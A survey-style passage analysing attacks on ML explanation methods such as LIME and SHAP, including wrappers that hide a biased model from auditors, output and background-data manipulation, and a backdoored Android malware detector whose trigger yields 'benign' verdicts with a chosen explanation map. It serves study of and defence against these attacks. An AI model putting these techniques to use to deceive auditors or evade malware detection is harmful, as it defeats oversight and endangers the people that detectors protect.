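*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) distinguishes four things an attacker might manipulate: the input, the dataset, the model and the system around it. A malware author can normally manipulate only the input. The other three are open to a dishonest vendor, an insider or someone who tampers with a model before the vendor ships it.

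### The wrapper attack

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2019) considers a company that wants to sell a biased classifier for decisions such as bail or credit. Regulators can query the classifier and will probably reject it if LIME or SHAP shows that race or gender drives its decisions. The company wants to pass this audit while keeping the biased decisions.

It can do so because the copies look artificial. In these tests, LIME added random noise to every feature. SHAP replaced a random subset of features with values from background data, a sample that represents ordinary inputs. Either method can produce a record that could not describe a real person. When Slack and colleagues plotted real records and LIME's copies in two dimensions, the two groups were clearly different.

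The company first makes such copies itself. It then trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate them from real records. Finally, it puts a wrapper around the biased model $f$:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\psi$ is a model that ignores the sensitive feature. The attacker's classifier gives real people biased predictions but uses $\psi$ for perturbed copies of an input. Almost all the inputs that LIME and SHAP submit are such copies, so they end up explaining $\psi$.

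Slack and colleagues tested the wrapper on three datasets: 6,172 defendants with risk scores for reoffending (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. The innocent model used one unrelated feature, which was synthetic in the first two and a real loan feature in the third. The table shows how often the wrapper kept the sensitive feature from getting the top score, and how often the wrapper built against SHAP still gave the biased model's prediction.

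| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Verdicts kept (SHAP wrapper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The wrapper built against LIME left every prediction unchanged. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the synthetic feature's coefficient went from 0 to 0.42.

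The disagreement rates in the last column weaken the SHAP results. In COMPAS, the biased model splits defendants almost evenly, so an unrelated model agrees with it about half the time. A 9% disagreement therefore suggests that the random forest misclassified about 18% of real defendants as copies, so they received the innocent model's prediction. For those people, an explanation that leaves out race is correct. By the same reasoning, about half of the real communities could have been misclassified, so the 100% in that row is less impressive than it looks.

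SHAP was also harder to fool when the innocent model combined two unrelated features. The wrapper then displaced race in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's completeness.

In an idealised case with $M$ features, the random forest makes no mistakes, the biased model outputs 1 for a person, and the innocent model outputs 0 on every copy. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last feature joins the group. Each feature is last in $1/M$ of the orders, so SHAP gives each a score of $1/M$. This hides race, but no harmless feature takes its place, and the identical scores might make an auditor suspicious. LIME doesn't have to account for the real output, and it gives every feature a score near 0.

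The attack depends on how well the random forest recognises copies. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines missed copies and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. SHAP's explanations began to shift at an F1 of about 0.45 and changed gradually as the score rose. LIME resisted the attack up to a higher F1 but was very vulnerable above 0.8.

An auditor gains little by changing LIME's or SHAP's settings. The attack on LIME worked equally well for kernel widths from a fifth of the default to somewhat above it, presumably because reweighting the copies makes no difference when the innocent model classifies all of them. Using 5 or 15 background clusters instead of 10 made SHAP no safer, and an all-zero background made the attack stronger. Switching interpreters helped more, since wrappers built against LIME didn't work on SHAP.

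All of this changes the model while preserving its verdict, except when the random forest makes a mistake. A dishonest vendor could use it to hide what a malware detector relies on, but a malware author can't install a wrapper in someone else's detector.

### Scores, verdicts and background data

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) presents Makrut, an attack on LIME that exploits the difference between a model's scores (soft labels) and its final verdicts (hard labels). Users act on the verdict, but LIME usually fits the scores, and many different scores lead to the same verdict.

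The simplest way to use this gap is to flatten the scores. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 could output 0.51 for everything it classifies as malicious and 0.49 for everything else. Its verdicts would stay the same, but no coefficient in LIME's explanation could exceed about 0.02.

With more classes, the gap is wide enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a network has ten classes, and one class wins exactly when feature $a$ is present. That class could have these scores:

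| | Without $c$ | With $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Without $a$ | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| With $a$ | 0.15 | 0.90 |

With ten classes, the classifier can predict a class that scores 0.15 if the other nine score lower, and it won't predict a class that scores 0.45 if another scores 0.50. Feature $a$ alone determines the verdict, but LIME with equal weights gives $c$ a larger coefficient (0.575) than $a$ (0.275).

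A detector with only two classes can't do this if its verdicts on the copies also depend on $a$ alone. The coefficient of $a$ minus that of $c$ equals the average score of copies with only $a$ minus the average score of copies with only $c$. The first average is above the threshold and the second is below it, so $a$ has the larger coefficient. A dishonest vendor could get around this limit by letting the detector misclassify some copies, which nobody would notice because the copies aren't real files.

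Hegde and colleagues use Makrut to make all of a model's explanations uninformative, to hide the features that decide an unfair model's verdicts, or to produce a chosen explanation whenever an input contains a trigger pattern. They warn that the attack works even if the auditor can verify that the answers come from the right model. Fitting LIME to verdicts instead of scores would presumably stop this attack, but not Slack's wrapper.

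None of the three purposes requires a malicious input to pass as benign. Noppel's thesis goes further and describes a joint attack, using backdoors in which a trigger produces both a chosen verdict and a chosen explanation. A file containing the trigger is enough to set off the attack, but someone must first have tampered with the model.

SHAP offers another opening, its background data, to an attacker who changes neither the model nor the input. Suppose a detector adds 2 to its score if an app can read messages, and this feature doesn't interact with any other. If a share $p$ of the background apps have the permission, SHAP gives it a score of

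$$2(1-p)$$

The permission's score is 1.9 with an ordinary background, in which 5% of apps have the permission, but 0.2 with a background chosen so that 90% have it. The verdict doesn't change, and completeness still holds because the classifier's average score over the background rises by the missing 1.7. An auditor could compare that average with the average over a separate sample of apps, but an attacker could keep it normal by choosing background apps that have the permission and little else that is suspicious.

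*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists data poisoning separately from model manipulation and backdoors, and biased background data fits best under data poisoning. The person who runs the interpreter usually picks the background data. A malware author could influence it only by getting many apps into the collection the vendor samples from.

### Changing only the input

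Research on input changes began with studies of unstable explanations rather than attacks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared explanations for neighbouring points in a synthetic dataset with two features. LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied widely between nearly identical points for a non-linear one. The paper defines robustness in terms of changes too small to affect the prediction much, so the result is not evidence about evasion.

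LIME can also give different explanations for the same prediction when neither the input nor the model has changed. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one prediction from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 randomly altered copies of the input each time. Only three features appeared consistently in the top five. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) added random noise to tabular data and found LIME the least robust of three interpreters overall, while SHAP was the steadiest on one of the measures.

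There is a theoretical limit on how fast LIME's explanation can change once sampling noise is out of the picture. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for a continuous version of LIME, the change in the map per unit of change in the input is at most

$$\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

Here $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the classifier's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the spread of the copies. Halving the spread doubles the limit. Unlike the bound of Lin and colleagues, the limit doesn't grow with the number of features. It is highest where the classifier is steep, which is often where an attacker would look for a change of verdict.

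Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, used this instability to attack LIME on text. Their method, XAIFooler, skips the words that LIME ranks highest and tries synonyms for the rest. It keeps a replacement if the explanation moves further from the original while the verdict and the meaning stay the same. It can replace up to a tenth of the words, or three words if that is more. In their leading example, a network diagnoses peptic ulcers from a patient's description. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third place in the explanation to eleventh without changing the diagnosis.

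The restriction to unimportant words makes the test more relevant to malware, because a malware author often can't remove the incriminating features either. The average effect was much smaller than the example suggests. On film reviews, 72% to 75% of LIME's top five words stayed in the top five after the attack, depending on the network. Burger and colleagues also measured LIME's randomness, and found that 82% or 83% stayed without any attack. The attack therefore pushed out, on average, about half a word more than LIME's randomness did. It affected the order of the words more, roughly doubling the change in ranks.

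Results for images are similar. LIME and SHAP usually divide an image into segments and hide whole segments at a time. *SAFARI* (2022) found that pixel noise can change where the segments fall, which may in turn change the explanation. Its initial tests suggest that LIME and SHAP lack robustness, especially when the explanation changes but the verdict does not.

Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, add semi-transparent coloured circles to an image and improve them by evolutionary search. Earlier attacks that adjusted single pixels needed many queries and struggled against coarse interpreters such as LIME. A circle has few parameters to search over and can cover much of a segment. The attack did better than previous methods on medical and natural images. Their abstract describes success against explanations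 but doesn't mention forcing the classifier to change its verdict, so the result is not evidence of a joint attack.

Biehler, Zhong and Shi (2021), in *SAGE*, attacked both the classifier's prediction and LIME's explanation. They used 1,800 greyscale images of defects in rolled steel, which a neural network sorted into six types with 99.9% accuracy. The attack alters an image to change both the predicted type and the region LIME highlights, while penalizing large or uneven alterations. In one example, the network's probability for the correct type fell from 99.6% to 19.5%, and it assigned 51.4% to a wrong type, which became its prediction.

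Across all the images, accuracy fell to about 30% of its original level. It is less clear how much the explanations changed. Biehler and colleagues report a change of 69.5%, which is the area where the old and new regions differ divided by the area of the new region. By that measure, two regions of equal size would still share about 65% of their area. Biehler and colleagues also give no figure for how much LIME's region changes between two runs on the same image, so some of the change could be sampling noise.

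The attack also changed pixels by about 18 of 255 brightness levels on average, while the white-box attack ADV2 never changed a pixel by more than 8. Biehler and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider who can inject data anywhere in a factory's systems. Their result is evidence that an altered input can change both the classifier's verdict and LIME's map, but the new map only had to differ from the old one, whereas a malware author would need a map that an analyst finds harmless.

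### What hinders an attacker who has only a file

The usual explanation for the shortage of joint attacks is that LIME and SHAP have no gradient to follow. This is true for an attacker who can only send queries, but with full access to the model it is mostly a practical problem. If the attacker fixes the random pattern of copies and LIME has no penalty term, each of LIME's coefficients is a weighted sum of the classifier's scores:

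$$a_i = \sum_z w_{i,z}\, f(z)$$

The weights $w_{i,z}$ depend on the pattern of copies and the kernel. If an image's segments stay fixed, the weights don't depend on its pixels, so an attacker who can differentiate $f$ can also differentiate the explanation. The same is true of the regression-based version of SHAP.

Running LIME at every step of an attack takes many queries. Burger and colleagues give 5,000 altered copies of a text as the default for one LIME explanation. The image attack QuScore averaged about 263 queries on ImageNet without using any explanation map. With LIME run at every step, a search of that length would need about 1.3 million queries. An attacker with a private copy of the detector might be able to run that many, but a vendor's online scanner would be very unlikely to allow it.

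Random sampling also makes the explanation harder for the attacker to predict, because the defender's interpreter will draw different copies, so the attack has to work on average, with some margin. But the randomness also helps hide the attack. An analyst who has seen LIME change two of its top five features between runs has little reason to be alarmed by a file whose explanation looks slightly odd. Drawing more copies makes the explanation more reliable, but also easier for an attacker to predict.

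Completeness makes SHAP harder to fool than LIME in some cases. Suppose the three-feature detector described earlier had four harmless features, each of which could switch off the malicious evidence. When all four are present, LIME with equal weights gives the message-reading permission a score of only 0.125, while each harmless feature gets 0.22 (ignoring signs). Shapley values give the permission 0.4 and each harmless feature 0.175, so the permission still ranks first.

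### What helps the attacker

Unnatural copies could help even an attacker who can't alter the model. A detector learns from real files, so its training doesn't ensure sensible scores on the copies. A malware author might find harmless additions that both change the verdict and make the detector's scores on the copies point to harmless features. None of these studies shows this for working malware.

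The interpreter's settings matter more here than they did against Slack's wrapper. With an unmodified detector, LIME's kernel width or SHAP's background can determine whether a malicious feature appears in the explanation at all, as in the three-feature example. An attacker who knows or correctly guesses these settings can prepare for them, and many users keep the defaults of public software. The next section covers several attacks on explanations that Mia and Pritom tested with security data.

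### SHLIME, a reply to the wrapper

Defenders have focused on Slack's wrapper. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) attributes the weakness to the unnatural copies of an input that LIME generates, and changes how LIME samples them. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) instead detects whether a model is hiding the features it uses, then reveals those features.

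In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) first repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping that the combined method, also called SHLIME, would fail as late as LIME and as gradually as SHAP. In their tests, its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, and then fell gradually.

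These tests used wrappers built against LIME or SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had built one against SHLIME. This matters because Slack and colleagues had already found that a wrapper built against LIME doesn't work on SHAP, whose scores were still largely accurate. A company that knew its auditors used SHLIME could train its random forest on both kinds of copies.

Multiplication is also a risky way to combine the scores. If an attacker drives a feature's LIME score to zero, the product is zero however high the SHAP score is, so fooling one interpreter can be enough to remove the feature from the explanation. SHAP scores can also be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication assuming they lie between 0 and 1, and two negative scores give a positive product. In the three-feature example, LIME with equal weights and SHAP both give the harmless feature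 −1.75. SHLIME would multiply these scores to get about +3.06, so the feature that hid the malware would look like the strongest evidence of malware.

With a very narrow kernel, LIME gives both malicious features a score of zero, so SHLIME would remove them from the explanation even though SHAP still shows them. An analyst who saw the LIME and SHAP maps side by side would at least notice that they disagree.

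## Tests on malware, intrusion and phishing data

A complete test of a joint attack on a malware detector would start with a working malicious program. The attacker would alter the program, confirm that it still does its harm, and submit it to an unmodified detector. The detector would have to return "benign", and the attribution map would have to appear to justify that verdict. Each experiment on security data meets some of these conditions.

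### Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack

*Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2020) presents the main joint attack designed for security data, which fools both the classifier and the interpreter. It also presents a variant that changes only the explanation map and leaves the prediction the same. Both attacks target gradient-based interpreters, although the attacker has only black-box access.

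An attacker who can't compute gradients needs another way to predict the interpreter's output. Mia and Pritom, who later rebuilt the attack, describe two steps. In the first, the attacker uses a small dataset to approximate the distributions of inputs and attribution maps. This can help because real inputs fill only a small part of feature space. Real apps, for example, use few of the possible combinations of permissions and calls, and their attribution maps have typical shapes too.

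The attacker then searches for a change $\delta$ that affects few features and minimises

$$D_{\text{verdict}}(x+\delta) + D_{\text{map}}(x+\delta) + R(\delta)$$

The first term measures the distance from the desired side of the decision boundary, the second measures the distance from the desired explanation, and $R$ penalises large changes. The distances are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, which compare two lists of shares that each add up to 1:

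$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the lists are identical and grows as they move apart.

According to Mia and Pritom, Kuppa and Le-Khac reported a success rate of at least 97.5% over 1,000 test samples from Drebin, a standard collection of Android apps. That rate is for the variant that changes only the map. Kuppa and Le-Khac state in their abstract that the joint variant achieved the attacker's goal on three security datasets and models, but they give no rate there. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in an overview of ways to evaluate explanations that the rates also depend on thresholds set in advance.

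Kuppa and Le-Khac later studied counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to be classified differently. They presented this work in the Signal Processing Society's 2023 webinar *Adversarial XAI methods in Cybersecurity*. The webinar doesn't provide a second test of the 2020 attack.

### A rebuild that almost never worked

Kuppa and Le-Khac published no code, so Mia and Pritom reimplemented the attack's core steps. They tested only the variant that preserves the verdict. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and the interpreters were integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which also compares an input with a baseline. They counted an attempt as successful if the verdict stayed the same and the KL divergence between the new map and the target map was below 0.05.

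They tried 50 samples from each of four datasets and let the attack change only numeric features.

| Dataset | Numeric features | All features | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent online shops | 3 | 12 | 8% |
| Phishing | 9 | 19 | 0% |
| Network intrusion | 5 | 8 | 0% |
| Malware | 28 | 29 | 0% |

The 8% is four shops. Chance can't account for the gap between these results and 97.5%. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 6%.

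The new implementation is the most likely cause. Mia and Pritom had to choose their own way to approximate the distributions, and a weakness in that step or in the search could have made the attack fail. They didn't test their version on Drebin, where the original had reportedly succeeded, so nobody can tell whether the attack is fragile or the new implementation failed to reproduce it.

The threshold seems a less likely cause, because the test allows visible differences. Suppose the target map gives three features 60%, 30% and 10% of the credit. A map of 50%, 35% and 15% has a divergence of 0.024 and passes, while a map of 40%, 40% and 20% has a divergence of 0.092 and fails. However, attribution scores can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so computing a divergence requires converting them to shares first. Mia and Pritom don't describe how they did this, and the choice could affect the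 results.

The restriction to numeric features doesn't explain the pattern either. All four successes came from the shop data, which had only three numeric features to change, while the malware data had the most. More features may have made the search harder, since the attack took 1.87 hours for the 50 shops and 22.13 hours for the 50 malware samples. But Drebin has far more features than any of these datasets, so if the original result is right, a large number of features isn't enough to defeat the attack.

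The four successes may overstate what an attacker could do. In the one Mia and Pritom illustrate, the attack changed the lengths of a domain name and a top-level domain to fractional values. Real lengths are whole numbers, so rounding might undo the attack. The feature rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.975 (unrelated to the success rate of the same size). With 12 features, three or four swaps between neighbours in the ranking would have about that effect, so an analyst would have read this map almost the same way.

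None of this tests the joint variant directly. Changing the verdict adds a requirement, but it could also make a benign-looking map easier to reach. If the interpreter is complete and the verdict stays "malicious", the map must add up to a high maliciousness score, whereas a typical benign map adds up to a low one. Changing the verdict removes that mismatch.

The 97.5% figure is for the easier goal on one dataset, and it has not been replicated. The near-zero rates are weak evidence that it doesn't carry over to other datasets.

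Mia and Pritom also rebuilt an attack that manipulates SHAP explanations by altering the input with a genetic algorithm. It barely changed how SHAP ranked the features. The rankings before and after the attack had a correlation of 0.92 in their malware example and between 0.95 and 1 elsewhere. Some altered values were also far outside the range of the original data. The attack had up to 500 rounds against linear and tree models but only 20 against neural networks, so the neural network results are weak evidence.

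### Attacks on the model or background data

Mia and Pritom also tested four attacks that alter the model, its outputs or SHAP's background data, and these worked much more widely. In each dataset, they chose one feature for the attacker to hide. Each row of the table gives one of their examples.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Example | Effect on the hidden feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | Scores the model returns | XGBoost, phishing | From second place to last |
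| The wrapper of Slack and colleagues | Model that answers queries | Neural network, online shops | From third place in LIME's ranking to outside the top five |
| Makrut | Model's parameters | Neural network, intrusion | From first place to third |
| Biased sampling | SHAP's background data | Linear model, intrusion | Importance reversed its direction |

In the phishing example, the hidden feature records whether a site uses HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol. All 134,850 benign sites in the data use HTTPS, but only about half of the malicious ones do, so the feature is useful for telling them apart. The shuffling attack reduced the feature's average SHAP score from 0.1 to almost zero.

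Two other versions of the shuffling attack, however, left the HTTPS feature visible. Makrut lowered the intrusion model's F1 score from 82.1% to 76.9%, a loss that a buyer might notice. Biased sampling worked best with the versions of SHAP for linear models and neural networks. With the tree and sampling versions, the importance of the hidden feature stayed about the same while that of other features changed.

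These results differ from those of the rebuilt input attacks partly because success is defined differently. Makrut counts as a success because the hidden feature fell two places, whereas the rebuild of Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack had to match an entire map. Several of the successes also concern importance averaged over many inputs. An auditor might look at that average, but an analyst deciding about one file looks at that file's map, which can differ from the average.

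I still think the contrast is real, because the genetic attack had no strict threshold to meet and hardly moved the rankings. An attacker who controls the model can change how it responds to every query the interpreter makes, whereas a malware author has to find one file that produces the right responses from a model someone else trained. All six attacks in Mia and Pritom's study also aimed to keep the classifier's verdict unchanged, so none of them would get malware past it.

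### A backdoor that changes the verdict and the explanation

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) reports the clearest success against both a malware classifier and its interpreter, using the kind of backdoor mentioned in the last section. The classifier labels an app that contains the trigger "benign", and the explanation map highlights features common in benign apps. The classifier treats apps without the trigger much as before.

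Noppel and colleagues call this a red-herring attack. On images, they also tested a version that changes the verdict but keeps the original explanation map. They consider it practically useless for malware, where a preserved map reveals the attack.

They used 129,728 Android apps, of which 12,735 were malicious. The classifier was a neural network with the same hidden layers as the Android detector of Warnecke and colleagues, trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. After ordinary training, the attacker tunes the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

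$$\sum_j (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f_\theta(x_j), y_j\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}\big(m_\theta(x_j), m_j\big)$$

The two losses serve the same purposes as in ADV2, but the attacker changes the model instead of the input. For an app without the trigger, $y_j$ is the correct label and $m_j$ is the map from the original network. For an app with the trigger, $y_j$ is "benign" and $m_j$ is a fixed map of the ten most common features of benign apps. Noppel and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.8, which gives most of the weight to the maps. They used gradient saliency as the interpreter.

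The trigger was a set of ten network addresses that rarely appear in the training apps. Addresses work well as a trigger because an app can contain one without using it. The detector reads an app's contents without running it, so the addresses don't have to exist.

The table gives averages over ten runs. Recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious.

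| Model and input | Recall | Precision | Top-ten features that match the intended map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 0.700 | 0.659 | – |
| Original, with trigger | 0.702 | 0.658 | – |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.810 | 0.574 | 88.3% |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 0.000 | – | 99.9% |

The backdoored detector missed all the malware carrying the trigger, and its explanation maps showed almost exactly the features the attacker had chosen. The same trigger had no effect on the original detector, so the attack needs a manipulated model.

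Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training. They mention that an attacker could get a manipulated model into use through outsourced training or by breaking in and replacing a deployed model. Either would be much harder than submitting a file, but once the model was in place, the attacker could disguise any number of malicious apps without further search.

The backdoor might be noticeable in ordinary use because it increases false alarms. Based on precision and recall, the original detector would raise about 360 false alarms for every 1,000 malicious apps, and the backdoored one about 600. Noppel and colleagues say the altered model favours benign verdicts, but its higher recall and lower precision suggest that it favours malicious verdicts for apps without the trigger. Precision varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.09), so another attacker might get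 a backdoor with fewer false alarms.

In one of their examples, the map of a malicious app without the trigger highlights its permission to draw over other windows, its access to the phone's location and its ability to run system commands. With the trigger, the top ten features include internet access and the entry that lets a user start the app from the home screen. Three features appear in both lists.

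The new list isn't entirely reassuring, because it also includes access to external storage and Base64 encoding, which the detector labels as obfuscation. Features common in benign apps don't necessarily look harmless to an analyst. The attacker also uses the same list for every triggered app, so anyone who compared the maps of many unrelated apps might notice the repetition.

Using gradient saliency as the interpreter helps the attacker here. It measures how the classifier would respond if a feature changed, so it can give a high score to a feature that an app lacks. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline can't give such a feature a high score, so the attacker could make it show the full list only for apps that already contain all ten features, or by adding the missing ones.

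### Disagreement and drift in ordinary maps

How suspicious a disguised explanation looks depends partly on how much ordinary explanations vary. Warnecke and colleagues compared six interpreters on four security systems, covering Android malware, malicious PDF files and vulnerable source code. The interpreters often produced considerably different top ten features for the same input. Each attack result therefore applies only to the interpreters tested.

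Explanations from a single interpreter can also vary when the classification doesn't. In the July 2026 study whose results on phishing addresses appeared earlier, Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of its trees, and random forests, which average them. They ran the attacks on phishing and network data and measured how much the SHAP scores changed.

An attribution map can change while the classifier's score stays the same. Suppose one tree in an XGBoost model adds 0.6 to the score if a connection has more than 100 packets, and another subtracts 0.6 if it carries more than 10,000 bytes. If a connection moves from just below both limits to just above them, the score doesn't change, but SHAP gives the packet count 0.6 more and the byte count 0.6 less. Completeness still holds because the two changes cancel out.

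Rajhans and Khawarev summarise the movement in an Explainability Stability Index (ESI). Let $D(\varepsilon)$ be the average change in a feature's SHAP score when the attack can alter each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ standard deviations. Then

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{D(\varepsilon)}{D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.3$. The table gives the results for ZOO. The average accuracy covers all the tested values of $\varepsilon$.

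| Dataset | XGBoost accuracy, clean | XGBoost accuracy under ZOO, average | XGBoost ESI | Random forest ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 98.1% | 98.0% | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusion) | 97.4% | 88.6% | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 99.8% | 97.3% | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.056 | 0.140 |

On the phishing and encrypted-traffic data, XGBoost's classifications hardly changed, but its stability scores were very low. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead the analyst.

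Rajhans and Khawarev's index, the ESI, measures how early the SHAP scores move as $\varepsilon$ grows, not how far, because it divides all movement by the movement at the largest $\varepsilon$. If the movement grows linearly, the ESI is 0.5 whether the scores end up changing by a thousandth or by ten. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index is relative.

The index of 0.056 for encrypted traffic shows this well. The experiment used ten values of $\varepsilon$, starting at zero. On that grid, the index is 0.056 if the map moves its full distance at the smallest nonzero change and no further after that. So XGBoost's map seems to have moved as far at 0.033 standard deviations as at 0.3. One possible reason is that many traffic features have the same value, such as zero, in most records. A tree can split the data right beside that value, and then even a tiny change in the right direction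 crosses the split.

Under Square Attack, another attack on the same data, XGBoost's SHAP scores moved by an average of 0.063 to 0.101 per feature on a log-odds scale. Ignoring sign, the changes add up to between 5 and 8 across 83 features. A log-odds change of 5 can take a probability from 92% to 8%, so the movement was substantial. But Square Attack also changed many verdicts, so these figures don't measure how far an explanation can move while the verdict stays the same.

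The comparison between XGBoost and random forests is also uncertain. When Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the ZOO experiments with five random seeds, the random forest had the higher index with all five on UNSW-NB15, four on the phishing and encrypted-traffic data, and three on NF-ToN-IoT. Under Square Attack, XGBoost had the higher index on the encrypted-traffic data, but its scores there changed by about ten times as much as the forest's, and the two models' scores are on different scales.

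Their earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), reports similar drift in a neural network trained on phishing data. It argues that SHAP scores move most for the features with the steepest gradients. But the examples it names for the two groups differ, with insecure forms and the number of dashes among the features with steep gradients, and links to outside resources among those with unstable scores.

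These experiments don't include a joint attack, because the attacker doesn't choose the new map. But they suggest a possible problem with explanation checks. ZOO's changes against XGBoost are close to random noise, and if small random changes can rearrange a map, ordinary variation in traffic might too. Analysts who treated every odd map as a warning would then face many false alarms.

### What a working file allows

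Most of these experiments directly change the numbers that a classifier takes as input. A malware author has to change the malware itself, and three limits make it harder to fool both the classifier and its explanation that way.

One limit is that an attack can produce impossible records, because features depend on each other. For example, a packet can hold only so many bytes. If the standard deviation of the byte count is 50,000, a change of 0.3 standard deviations could add 15,000 bytes to a connection with two packets, more than two packets can carry on an ordinary network. Rajhans and Khawarev note that none of their five attacks rules out such records.

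Yes-or-no features have a similar problem. If half the websites in a dataset have some feature, its standard deviation is 0.5, so the largest change in the tests is 0.15, and rounding to 0 or 1 undoes it.

Attackers may have more freedom to alter phishing pages than malware or network traffic. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that the attacker builds the phishing page and so controls most of the features in its address and structure. A longer address or another subdomain doesn't stop the page from collecting passwords. A joint attack that keeps whole-number features whole and preserves the links between features may therefore be easier to build for phishing pages than for apps, but these studies don't test one.

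Another limit is that an attacker can often add features but not remove them. As the additive detector showed, the attacker can then lower the scores of the incriminating features only by adding features that interact with them, and has to find these without necessarily being able to inspect the detector.

Adding code to an app also has side effects. In the earlier three-feature detector, the harmless feature $c$ switches off the malicious features $a$ and $b$. If the only available code that contains $c$ also needs a permission that adds 0.8 to the score, the app's score is $-0.2$ and the verdict is still "benign". But SHAP with a zero baseline now gives the new permission 0.8, more than the 0.75 it gives $b$. In trying to hide two features, the attacker has added another suspicious one to the map, and hiding it may require more code with more side effects.

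The most basic limit on these attacks is that the altered file must still work. *DroidBreaker*, a paper on attacks against Android malware detectors, finds that existing attacks are largely impractical on real apps. Many transplant whole modules from benign apps, which adds many unintended features and often prevents the altered app from building. Attacks that insert only a few kinds of component have limited success. Some that also disguise the app's code produce files that look valid but don't work.

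*DroidBreaker* also finds that earlier studies overstated their success rates because they checked only that an altered app could be installed and started. Malware can pass that test even if it can no longer steal messages. This weakens the evidence from Pierazzi and colleagues, who also transplanted benign code but had to fool only the classifier. An attack that must fool the explanation as well puts more demands on the same file, so an even smaller share of the altered apps would probably work.

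The backdoor experiment avoids much of this difficulty, because adding unused addresses to an app is unlikely to break it. However, Noppel and colleagues don't report rebuilding apps with the trigger and checking their behaviour. Their attack also requires a manipulated detector. Kuppa and Le-Khac's joint variant doesn't alter the detector, but their abstract describes no test on running malware.

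There is therefore very little evidence for a complete joint attack on working malware. None of these studies reports a success rate for malicious files that still do harm, evade an unmodified detector and produce a benign-looking explanation map.

Separate success rates can't fill this gap. Suppose 90% of altered files evade the detector, 80% still work and 60% have a convincing map. The share that meets all three conditions could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much the failures overlap. It could be closer to 30% if the changes that make the map convincing also break the program. A useful test would run each altered file, record its verdict and map, and count only the files that meet all three conditions.

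## Tests of defences: several interpreters and adversarial training

A defence against joint attacks can make wrong verdicts rarer, or it can make the map reveal more of them. Suppose a share $s$ of attacked inputs flips the classifier's verdict, and the explanation check catches a share $c$ of those flips. The share that gets past both is

$$s(1-c)$$

Hardening the classifier lowers $s$, but only a higher $c$ restores the value of the explanation check, and improving one can worsen the other. For example, if every attack flips the verdict and analysts catch 60% of the flips, 40% of attacks get through. If a defence halves the number of flips but makes the explanation maps change so little that analysts catch only 20% of them, the same 40% of attacks get through.

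Noppel and Wressnegger say that defences against attacks on explanations are scarce compared with defences against ordinary evasion. The tests below mostly measure $s$ or $c$, and none measures both for a joint attack.

### Asking several interpreters

Zhang and colleagues suggest running several interpreters on each input, because an image built to fool one of them usually fools the others less well. They did not build such an ensemble, and they point out two difficulties: interpreters give different maps even for ordinary inputs, and an attacker could target all of them at once.

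One way to score disagreement is to scale each map so that the sizes of its entries add up to 1, then average the L1 distance over all pairs of interpreters:

$$S(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert \bar m_i(x)-\bar m_j(x)\rVert_1$$

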